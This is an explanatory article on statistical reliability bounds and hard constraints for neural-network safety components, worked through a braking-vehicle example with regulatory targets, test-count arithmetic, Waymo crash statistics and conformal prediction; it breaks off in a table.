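# Statistical guarantees and hard behavioural constraints for learned safety components

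## What a safety guarantee for a learned component claims

A learned predictor is a component fitted to data, usually a neural network, that estimates something about the world or the consequences of an action. Engineers build such components into vehicles, aircraft and industrial plant, where a wrong estimate can injure people, so whoever approves the system wants some assurance about how it will behave. Safety engineering offers two kinds of assurance. A statistical guarantee bounds how often the component fails, with a stated level of confidence. A hard constraint is a condition that the system must satisfy at every step. A hard constraint differs from a statistical guarantee with the failure rate set to zero, as a simple case shows.

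A vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. A neural network estimates the distance to the obstacle from camera images, and a controller uses the estimate to decide when to brake. The brakes take effect half a second after the command, during which the vehicle travels 10 m. They then slow it at 8 m/s², which takes another 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m. The vehicle therefore needs 35 m to stop, so with a 5 m margin the controller brakes fully whenever the estimated distance is 40 m or less. Each approach to an obstacle is a demand, meaning an occasion on which the network must respond safely. The network fails on a demand if its estimates delay braking so long that the vehicle hits the obstacle.

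### The two claims

A US committee, in the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), asked developers to state three things in any claim of this sort: the property, the level to which it holds, and the assumptions about the environment. Its railway example shows why the level has to go with the property. A signal that wrongly shows "stop" once in 10,000 hours delays some trains, whereas a wrong "go" might be tolerable once in 100 million hours. For the vehicle, the two claims look like this:

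| | Statistical guarantee | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | With confidence 1 − δ over the test data, the failure probability p is at most ε | For every state and time the assumptions cover, the vehicle brakes fully if the obstacle is within 40 m |
| In symbols | Pr over test data (p ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ | for all t and all covered states: distance ≤ 40 m ⇒ full braking |
| Ranges over | Demands, weighted by how often they occur | Every covered state, however rare |
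| Leans on | Test demands that match real use | An accurate distance and a working brake command |

The failure probability p is the chance that the network fails on a demand drawn at random from its operating distribution, the mix of situations the vehicle meets in real use. The true value of p is unknown, and ε is an upper bound on it. With ε = 10⁻⁴, at most one demand in 10,000 ends in a collision, on average. δ is the chance that the engineers happened to draw an unusually easy set of test demands and so certified an upper bound below the true p.

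Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, describes 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claimed property holds, which is how most people understand it. Strictly, p is a fixed number, and 95% confidence means that at least 95% of the test campaigns the engineers might have run would have given a correct upper bound on p. Getting from that to a probability about this particular network requires a prior belief about networks of its kind.

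A small δ does not make up for a large ε. If engineers reach ε = 0.01 with δ at one in a billion, they can be almost certain that the vehicle hits no more than one obstacle in a hundred, but it may well be hitting that many. A bound of ε = 10⁻⁹ at δ = 0.5 is no better, because the procedure that produced it may be wrong half the time. In *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), guidance from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation to its inspectors, a conservative failure probability is one at 95–99% confidence, but analysts modelling a whole plant usually work with 50% "best estimates". A failure probability of 10⁻⁴ quoted without its confidence level could therefore be either kind.

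The two numbers do combine in one respect. The chance that a network passes certification and then fails on its next demand is at most ε + δ: either the ceiling is right and ε applies, or it is wrong and the guarantee is silent. At ε = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 0.01 that sum is about one in a hundred, nearly all of it from δ. (Real tests usually do better than this, because a network far worse than its ceiling would rarely survive a long run without a failure.)

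The hard claim contains neither number, but it depends on assumptions. For example, on ice that limits braking to 2 m/s², stopping takes 100 m, so full braking no longer prevents the collision even if the vehicle obeys the 40 m rule on every step. A proof can also involve chance directly. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys certificates which show that a deterministic system, started from permitted states, never enters its unsafe set. For a system with random dynamics, the same kind of certificate bounds the probability of entering it. Such a bound has only an ε if the engineers know the randomness exactly, but it also has a δ if they have to learn about the system from sampled data.

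### Chance in the world and ignorance about it

ε bounds how often the network fails because of conditions that occur at random, such as glare, rain and oddly shaped obstacles. Statisticians call this randomness aleatory uncertainty, and more testing does not reduce it while the network stays the same. δ reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and shrinks with more test data.

A network that always returns the same estimate for the same image can still have a failure probability, because the images it receives vary randomly. ONR makes this point about software in general, which it says fails systematically, whenever its inputs happen to lead through a fault, whereas hardware mostly fails at random. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, attaches its numerical targets to random failures of a whole safety function and gives no explicit number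 for the software. Ladkin reports that distinction but declines to endorse it. Whether or not one accepts it, p describes the network and its surroundings together, so p changes if the vehicle moves to a snowier city, even though the network stays the same.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) separates three kinds of uncertainty in its Regulatory Guide 1.174 on plant risk analysis, and δ covers only the first. Parameter uncertainty is not knowing the value of a failure rate within a model that analysts take to be correct. Model uncertainty is not knowing whether the model is correct. Completeness uncertainty comes from contributions to risk that nobody has analysed, and the NRC considers its size difficult, if not impossible, to determine. For the vehicle, δ covers the parameter uncertainty about p that remains because the test was finite. It does not cover the chance that the test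 roads differ from the real ones, or that the engineers overlooked a whole class of hazard.

Ladkin gives an example of an overlooked dependence. A developer had deliberately avoided making software depend on GPS and assured assessors that it did not. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. A failure-free record at 99% confidence, gathered where nobody was jamming GPS, would not have revealed this dependence.

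### Per demand, per hour and per lifetime

A failure probability means little until someone says what it is per. Brown (2000), in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, contrasts a trip that closes a feed valve when pressure passes a limit, for which the natural measure is failure per demand, with a control loop that must hold a temperature down at all times, for which it is failure per hour. For a protective function that acts on demand, the conversion is

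accident frequency = failure probability per demand × demand frequency.

Suppose the vehicle's network fails on one demand in 10,000 and the vehicle has to brake for an obstacle five times an hour. The collision rate is then 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Over a working life of 5,000 hours, the vehicle meets 25,000 demands, so the expected number of collisions is 2.5. If demands fail independently, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − e^(−2.5), or about 92%. Reducing the rate to 10⁻⁸ per hour would require a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per demand. A million such vehicles would still have about 50 collisions in total over their working lives.

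The demand frequency depends on the environment, so it can change even if the component does not. The National Research Council describes an industrial protection system that may fail once in a thousand demands and is assumed to face at most 10 demands a year, which works out to one accident a century. If there are actually 100 demands a year, the same failure rate gives one accident a decade. The Council says operators should then withdraw the system, or protect the plant in some other way, until they have re-examined the safety case.

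### What regulators mean by "very low"

Aviation has the most demanding targets. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) grades failure conditions on large airplanes by severity and gives each grade an average probability per flight hour. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets separate targets for functions that act rarely and for those that act often or continuously. Its safety integrity levels run from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Nuclear regulators set targets for the whole plant and for single systems within it.

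| Source | What the figure applies to | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Major failure condition (significant loss of safety margin) | order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less |
| FAA | Hazardous (serious or fatal injury to a few people) | order of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour or less |
| FAA | Catastrophic (multiple deaths, normally loss of the airplane) | order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less |
| IEC 61508, in Brown | Rarely used function, levels 1 to 4 | below 10⁻¹, 10⁻², 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ per demand |
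| IEC 61508, in Ladkin | Continuous function, levels 1 to 4 | below 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| ONR | Single computer-based system, classes 3, 2, 1 | best claim 10⁻², 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ (per demand, or per year if continuous) |
| NRC | Reactor core damage; large early release of radioactivity | 10⁻⁴; 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year |

The exponents cannot be compared directly because their units differ. A reactor-year has 8,760 hours, so the NRC's 10⁻⁴ for core damage is roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour, and its 10⁻⁵ for a large release is close to the airliner figure. The NRC uses both as guidelines when it judges changes to a plant, and describes the boundaries as indicative. According to Brown, IEC 61508 requires a function that acts more than once a year to meet an hourly target, so the vehicle, with five demands an hour, cannot use the standard's lenient per-demand column.

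According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators derived the aviation figure from a target for fatal accidents caused by aircraft systems, which were about a tenth of all fatal accidents. They aimed for fewer than one such accident in 10 million flight hours and assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause one. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 100 gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition. The FAA also states the target in terms of lifetimes, saying that a catastrophic failure condition should not be expected to occur in the total operational life of all airplanes of the type.

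ONR's row, by contrast, limits what an operator may claim. ONR considers 10⁻⁴ the best that anyone can currently justify for one computer-based safety system. The Sizewell B reactor in England needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand from its protection as a whole, typically split as 10⁻³ from one system and 10⁻⁴ from another, and the justification relied on the second being simple hardware. The FAA does not expect manufacturers to demonstrate 10⁻⁹ by running software until it fails. It accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible and relies on disciplined development instead. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, whatever its probability. A vehicle in which one wrong distance estimate is enough to kill someone would have difficulty meeting that requirement, even with a very small ε.

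### Constraints that a person can check

A constraint is interpretable if a person can read it and check whether a given action broke it. The 40 m rule is interpretable because anyone shown a record with the obstacle at 37 m and the brakes at 30% can see a violation without knowing anything about neural networks. The rule "keep the learned risk score below 0.2" is equally short and exact, but a reader can confirm that the score was 0.15 and still have no idea what the rule forbade, because the score's meaning is hidden in the network that computes it. Interpretability therefore depends more on a rule's terms than on its length. Each term has to name something that a person can establish independently, such as a distance that an investigator could check with a tape measure.

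The controller can only estimate the distance, and a rule about the estimated distance is different from a rule about the true distance.

### Two hard cases

On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy winds. Its software kept reverse thrust disabled unless both main landing gears were compressed. The aircraft aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, ran off the end of the runway and struck an embankment, killing one of the pilots and injuring dozens of people. The official investigation noted the software's deficiencies but blamed the crew for not aborting the landing. The National Research Council judges that the software met its specification flawlessly. The designers had wanted to disable reverse thrust only in the air, and had assumed that an aircraft without compressed gear must be airborne. The hard claim, as defined above, was true throughout.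 A statistical claim would have been true or false depending on whether "failure" meant breaking the rule or failing to slow the aircraft, which is a good reason to define failure by the harm.

The vehicle can fail in the same way. Suppose the network overestimates every distance by 10 m and the rule refers to the estimate. The controller brakes when the estimate reaches 40 m, so the log contains no violation. But the obstacle is only 30 m away, and the vehicle hits it at about 9 m/s (32 km/h). Rewriting the rule in terms of true distance lets an investigator see the violation afterwards, but gives the controller no new information to act on. The rule protects people only if someone bounds the network's error, and that bound will usually have its own ε and δ.

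The other case is a system that rarely fails, but whose failures all fall on the same people. Suppose the network fails on one demand in a million, one demand in 10,000 involves a person in a wheelchair, and all the failures are among those. The failure probability for wheelchair users is then 10⁻⁶/10⁻⁴, or one in a hundred, even though the statistical claim at ε = 10⁻⁶ is still true. A ceiling of ε over everyone permits a failure probability of up to ε/q for a group that makes up a share q of demands, and if q is no larger than ε, the network could fail that group every time. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose this, because ONR, like most authorities, wants test cases in proportion to how often they occur in use. The roughly 46,000 failure-free tests that it associates with 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence would include about five wheelchair users. The remedy is to state and test a separate ε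 for each group that matters, but this only works for groups that someone has thought of.

A hard constraint applies to every case, so a good average cannot hide failures that affect one group. A rule that applies "whenever the obstacle is within 40 m" covers a wheelchair user as much as a parked lorry. However, it protects people only if the distance estimates are right. If the network consistently places wheelchair users 10 m too far away, the controller can follow its rule for everybody using those estimates and still hit wheelchair users.

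## Bounding a failure probability by testing

The most direct way to bound a failure probability is to run the component on demands drawn from its operating distribution and count the failures. For the vehicle, each test is one approach to an obstacle, and the engineers need to know how many approaches, n, to run before claiming that p is at most ε.

### When every test passes

Suppose the network handles all n approaches safely. If p were exactly ε, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − ε)ⁿ, and if p were larger it would be smaller still. The engineers therefore choose n so that

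(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ

and a network worse than ε then has a chance of at most δ of passing. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε). For small ε this is very close to ln(1/δ)/ε, or about 3/ε at 95% confidence.

| ε | Tests with no failures, 95% confidence | Tests with no failures, 99% confidence | Tests with one failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | about 4,740 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | about 47,400 |
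| 10⁻⁶ | 2,995,731 | about 4.6 million | about 4.7 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion | about 4.7 billion |

Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra tests than lowering the bound on the failure probability. Reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a billion multiplies the number of tests by seven, whereas reducing ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹ multiplies it by 100,000. At five obstacles an hour, one vehicle would meet 29,956 of them in about eight months of continuous driving, and 3 billion in about 68,000 years.

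A zero-failure test also often fails networks that meet the requirement. A network with p = 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 approaches without a collision. To pass 95% of the time, its p must be about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, nearly 60 times lower than the bound the test supports.

### When some tests fail

If k of the n tests fail, the engineers can still compute an exact upper bound, which carries the names of the statisticians Clopper and Pearson. It is the value p_U at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly δ:

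Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) p_Uⁱ (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways of choosing i tests out of n. Any p above p_U would make so few failures even less likely. With k = 0 the sum has one term and reduces to the zero-failure formula.

Suppose the engineers observe one collision in 29,956 approaches. The upper bound on the collision probability p solves (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, which gives p = 1.58 × 10⁻⁴. At this value, the two terms are about 0.009 and 0.041. The observed rate, one in 29,956, is about a fifth of the bound. To claim 10⁻⁴ with one collision, the engineers would have needed about 47,400 approaches.

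Testers also have to choose the plan in advance. Suppose they intend to stop after 29,956 tests if there are no collisions, but to continue to 47,400 if there is one. A network with p = 10⁻⁴ then has two chances to pass. It passes at the first stage 5% of the time and at the second stage another 2.6% of the time, so the real δ is 7.6%.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

Aerospace engineers ran into these numbers long before anyone put neural networks into vehicles. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no practical amount of testing can establish the reliability that such software needs. Their argument has five steps:

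1. Software does not wear out, so its failures are random only because its inputs are.
2. If each input causes a failure with the same probability p, and the program receives K inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), or very nearly 1 − e^(−Kpt).
3. The requirement is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission. By the formula in step 2, the mean time to failure must then be about 10¹⁰ hours.
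4. Someone who treats the program as a black box, looking only at inputs and outputs, has to run it until it fails. With several copies running at once, the expected time to the first failure is the mean time to failure divided by the number of copies. One copy needs 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, and 10,000 copies need 114 years.
5. Fault-tolerant systems are expensive, so testers can rarely afford more than ten copies, and a single failure would still leave a very imprecise estimate.

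Waiting for a failure-free run instead of a failure does not help, because showing a failure rate below 10⁻¹⁰ per hour with 95% confidence takes 3 × 10¹⁰ failure-free hours. Avoiding the conclusion requires challenging step 4, either by running tests faster or by using information from outside the test.

Reliability growth models were a popular way to estimate a program's reliability. Programmers test a program, repair each fault as it appears, and extrapolate the falling failure rate to estimate how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs, roughly following a straight line on a logarithmic scale. At ten inputs a second, the requirement is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the line reaches after 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would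 be so rare that finding it would take 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the line stays straight. Butler and Finelli also rejected multiplying the failure probabilities of separately written programs, because measuring how often the programs fail together would require an equally long test.

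Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why debugging gives diminishing returns. In their example, a command and control system, total execution time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them lowers the failure rate less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

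### How much a clean record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a tester should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. They used Bayes' theorem, which combines a prior belief about the failure rate with the evidence from the test. For a tester who starts with no idea of the rate, the chance of surviving a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A thousand hours of testing without failure therefore give even odds of another thousand without failure, but only about one chance in a thousand of another million. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours require a billion failure-free hours of testing. A tester who needs a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe before starting that the component will run for a million hours without failing.

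Such a belief is hard to justify from the quality of the development work. Suppose a development method has succeeded in all n previous projects and an assessor had no earlier view of its success rate. The expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successes there is still one chance in twelve that the new system misses its target, which is very weak support for a claim about one failure in a billion. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 also recognises that probabilistic tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, although it highly recommends them for software at its strictest level.

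### Testing faster than real time

Butler and Finelli made one exception to their conclusion, for systems that receive inputs infrequently. If testing one input takes R hours and the system receives K inputs an hour, the expected length of the test is RKt divided by the failure probability permitted over t hours of operation. With R fixed at a tenth of a second, the test takes 1.14 million years at ten inputs a second, 31.7 years at one an hour, and 16 days at one a month.

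They doubted that this would help many real systems. A flight-control computer takes ten or more inputs a second, and nobody can slow it down. Slower systems usually do more work on each input, which increases R. Someone also has to decide whether each answer was right, which can take longer than producing it.

The vehicle's network looks like a better candidate for testing. It processes many images a second but faces only five demands an hour, and engineers can copy it onto as many computers as they can pay for. Butler and Finelli's target implies 5 × 10¹⁰ approaches. If a computer could process a complete approach in a tenth of a second, one computer would need 158 years but a thousand would need only 58 days, so computing power is no longer the obstacle.

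The engineers would still need 50 billion test approaches as varied as real ones, with the true distance known for each. If they replay a million recorded approaches 50,000 times each, they have still tested only a million distinct approaches, which supports ε = 3 × 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence. If they generate the images in a simulator, the bound applies only to simulated approaches, and they have to show separately that real ones are no harder. Importance sampling, which concentrates tests on dangerous situations, reduces the number of runs but still requires knowing how often those situations occur.

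Littlewood and Strigini made much the same point about software in general in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looked back after two decades. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubts were now about the test equipment and the method for deciding whether each test passed. They considered their original message still valid and found that some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of the UK EPR, a proposed British reactor, needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per demand, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B. They also denied having set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, which others had read into their work. In their view, the limit depends on the system and on what evidence someone can collect about it. A figure like ONR's 10⁻⁴ therefore reflects a regulator's judgement about a class of systems,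 and a tester with better evidence could in principle justify a lower figure.

### The premises behind the count

A bound from testing holds only for the mix of demands the engineers tested. Suppose a certain kind of obstacle turns up once in 10,000 approaches on real roads but never in the tests. If the network hits every one, p is at least 10⁻⁴, even after three billion clean tests. To claim 10⁻⁹, the engineers need to be sure that the situations missing from their tests make up less than one approach in a billion, unless they have some other reason to think the network handles them. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody could convert a reliability measured in one environment into a prediction for another, because nobody knew how to measure the stress an environment places on software.

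The formulas also assume independent trials. A camera that records ten images a second produces 29,956 images in 50 minutes, probably all in the same weather, so the engineers should count approaches rather than images. Approaches from the same drive may not be independent either. If 29,956 approaches come from 300 drives, and whatever makes the network fail (low sun, say) lasts for a whole drive, the engineers have closer to 300 independent trials, which would support only ε = 0.01 if none failed.

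Each test also needs a reliable judge of whether the network failed. A judge that misses half of all failures at random doubles the bound, which is a small correction on this scale. But mistakes are rarely random. If a second neural network supplies the "true" distances and also places wheelchair users 10 m too far away, it will pass every failure of that kind, and more tests will not expose the problem. People are better judges but slow. At one minute per test, three billion tests would take 5,700 years of nonstop work. A judge that wrongly reports a failure once in a million tests would also produce about 3,000 false alarms in three billion, and engineers would have to investigate them all to be sure none was real.

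Finally, the result applies only to the exact network that the engineers tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, that this can make the system worse by any amount, and that only a long run without failures afterwards restores confidence. Retraining can change every weight in a neural network, so it is harder to argue that the old behaviour has survived than it is after an edit to a few lines of code.

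### What driving data can settle

Kalra and Paddock applied this method to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. They treated each mile as a trial and calculated how many miles the cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers in the US. Human drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

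| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate a rate like the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

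A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before putting the cars on sale. In December 2025 a contributor to a system-safety mailing list questioned the assumption of only 100 cars, in a thread titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But those cars would already be in everyday use, so the public would bear the risk while developers gathered the evidence.

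By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the smallest mileage Kalra and Paddock gave for deaths. Waymo says it drives over 4 million miles a week. At 4 million a week, the 11 billion miles would take about 53 years.

For injuries the evidence is already strong. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a 95% reduction. Those figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. With three events, the exact upper bound at 95% confidence is 0.029 per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.21. Chance cannot explain that gap, so a sceptic would have to argue that the benchmark is about seven times too high. At 25 mph the same bound is 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is still about 700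 times the FAA's figure for catastrophic failures.

An independent study of about 50 million miles supports the result for injuries. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people would typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. Results for crashes in general were less uniform across cities, with 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

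Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to show a lower death rate than that of human drivers. At the national human rate, that distance would produce about three deaths. Even with no deaths, the upper bound would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate, and a single death would raise it to 1.75. Waymo's tables also combine deaths with serious injuries and give no separate death rate. The national figure is a poor benchmark for city streets because it covers every kind of road and includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the average rate.

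Small samples can also make a system look safer than it is. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that typical drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the distance its cars drove in Atlanta, where its cars had none. Average drivers would also have had no serious crashes over that distance about 30% of the time.

The premises behind the count apply here too. Waymo's cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026), so their record provides little evidence about country lanes. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive in California. Empty cars have nobody aboard to injure, which lowers the injury count regardless of driving skill. However, airbag deployments depend less on how many people are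 aboard, and they also fell by 82%. Failures are hard to count mainly for human drivers, because many of their crashes go unreported. Waymo relies on an estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

Strigini observes in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* that manufacturers keep updating their vehicles, whereas the usual statistical models assume that neither the vehicle nor its surroundings change. Several versions of the system therefore drove the 271 million miles, and the newest may have driven only a small part of them.

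### Adding what engineers knew before the test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything the developers knew before testing. Analysts can include such knowledge using Bayes' theorem, but they normally need a complete prior distribution (a probability for every possible value of p), and no engineer has one. They often use a mathematically convenient curve instead, and its shape can determine the result when the tests contain few or no failures.

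Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor state a few beliefs about the failure probability p without specifying a full prior distribution. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) took an early step in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, which starts from an expert's limited beliefs. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) extended the method to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The assessor states a prior confidence θ that p is no higher than some ambitious engineering goal g, and a lower bound on p for any vehicle, such as 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because tyres and engines occasionally fail. Many prior distributions fit those two statements, and Zhao and colleagues prove which one gives the lowest confidence, after testing, that p is at most ε.

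After a clean record, the worst case puts probability θ exactly at g and the remaining 1 − θ just above ε. Bayes' theorem then gives

final odds = θ/(1 − θ) × ((1 − g)/(1 − ε))ⁿ

and setting these odds equal to (1 − δ)/δ gives the number of clean miles:

n ≈ ln[ (1 − δ)/δ × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (ε − g).

In the published example, ε is the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile and g is a hundred times lower. With θ = 0.9, the assessor needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With θ = 0.1, the assessor needs 476 million. The two methods require the same mileage when θ is about one half.

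The saving comes from the assessor's prior confidence, θ. An assessor with θ = 0.9 starts at odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, so the driving only has to roughly double the odds. With θ = 0.95, the assessor would need no driving. The saving is therefore real only if someone can justify 90% confidence that the death rate is one hundredth of the human rate. Justifying that by testing alone would take about 21 billion miles without a death.

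Zhao and colleagues expect the justification to come mainly from simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. Past experience could then show what share of similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to have no dangerous faults. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 paper likewise treats good development practice as evidence that a system may be free of faults altogether, rather than as evidence for a particular failure rate. The argument is plausible for a small monitor that brings a car to a stop, but much weaker if the monitor relies on a neural network to detect obstacles.

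The method also cannot support a claim below g, however many miles are driven without a failure. The assessor has not specified how p is distributed below this goal, so the worst case never falls below g.

If one death occurs, however, an assessor with θ = 0.9 needs 3.9 billion miles to claim a rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile, whereas classical statistics requires 243 million. The worst-case prior now puts the optimistic 90% of belief at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, where even one death would be extremely unlikely, so the death counts heavily against that belief. The size of this penalty depends on the floor, which is hard to determine. Setting it at 10⁻¹² would cut the requirement to about 2.2 billion miles.

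Zhao and colleagues also extend the method to software updates, where the assessor has some confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. If the old version has driven 69 million clean miles and the assessor is 99% confident in the update, the new version needs a further 19 million clean miles to support the same claim. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million. This is more than the old version needed, because the new version has only the comparison to rely on instead of the strong prior evidence the old one started with. The same calculation applies to a move to another city.

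They advise against using a falling rate of disengagements, when a human safety driver takes over, as a substitute for this evidence. Drivers may take over less often because they have come to trust the car too much, and a downward trend does not show that the latest update was an improvement.

Strigini proposes estimating the chance of no deaths over a limited period ahead, which feasible testing can support, rather than a death rate for the whole life of a fleet. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the vehicle is far safer than it needs to be, a clean record gives a chance of well over 90% that the next period will also be clean, even if it is five times as long. A year without a serious accident in one vehicle could then justify five more vehicle-years of operation. If those are also clean, the six together could justify another thirty. The fleet grows only as fast as its record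 allows, and each step assumes that the vehicles and the roads stay the same.

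## Bounding a predictor's uncertainty with conformal prediction

Counting collisions shows only whether the vehicle as a whole fails. Engineers can also measure how wrong its distance estimates tend to be. If the network rarely overestimates a distance by more than 4 m, the controller can subtract 4 m from every estimate before applying the 40 m rule. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, is a way to choose that margin from data. It replaces a single estimate with a set of values that misses the true value with probability at most α, the miss rate engineers are willing to accept. The probability that the set contains the true value is called its coverage.

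### From scores to a margin

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. For the vehicle, it works like this:

1. Engineers train the network and then assemble a calibration set of n examples that played no part in the training. Here it is one image from each of 999 approaches, with the true distance measured independently.
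2. They give each example a score, which is high when the prediction is bad. Only overestimates delay braking, so the score is the estimated distance minus the true distance.
3. They sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With α = 0.01, k is 990. Suppose the 990th smallest score is 4.2 m.
4. For a new image, the set contains every distance that would score 4.2 m or less, which means every distance from the estimate minus 4.2 m upwards.

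The controller acts on the lower end of the set, so it now brakes when the estimate falls to 44.2 m. Using n + 1 instead of n accounts for the new example. With 100 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the method therefore uses the 91st score instead of the 90th.

The proof requires only exchangeability, the assumption that calibration and future examples could be reordered without changing their joint distribution. Independent draws from one operating distribution satisfy it. Suppose someone could add the new image's score to the other 999. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. If its rank is 990 or lower, at most 989 calibration scores lie below it, so it is smaller than the 990th of them and the set contains the true distance. If its rank is 991 or higher, the set misses. Therefore

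coverage = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

which here is 990/1,000. Ties can only raise the coverage.

The argument holds however good or bad the network is, but a poor network gets a large margin, which makes the vehicle brake far too early. The margin can also vary from image to image. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) describes starting with any rough estimate of the error, perhaps from a second neural network, and scoring each example by how far the real error exceeds that estimate. Calibration then corrects the rough estimate, so the margin can be wide in fog and narrow in sunshine.

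### Margins for very low miss rates

The k-th smallest score exists only if k is no larger than n. That requires (1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n, or

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

With fewer examples, the only valid margin is infinite. The set then contains every possible distance, and the controller has to brake all the time.

| Miss rate α | Examples needed for a finite margin | Examples needed for 95% confidence in the margin |
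|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 99 | 299 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9,999 | 29,956 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 999,999 | 2,995,731 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 999,999,999 | about 3 billion |

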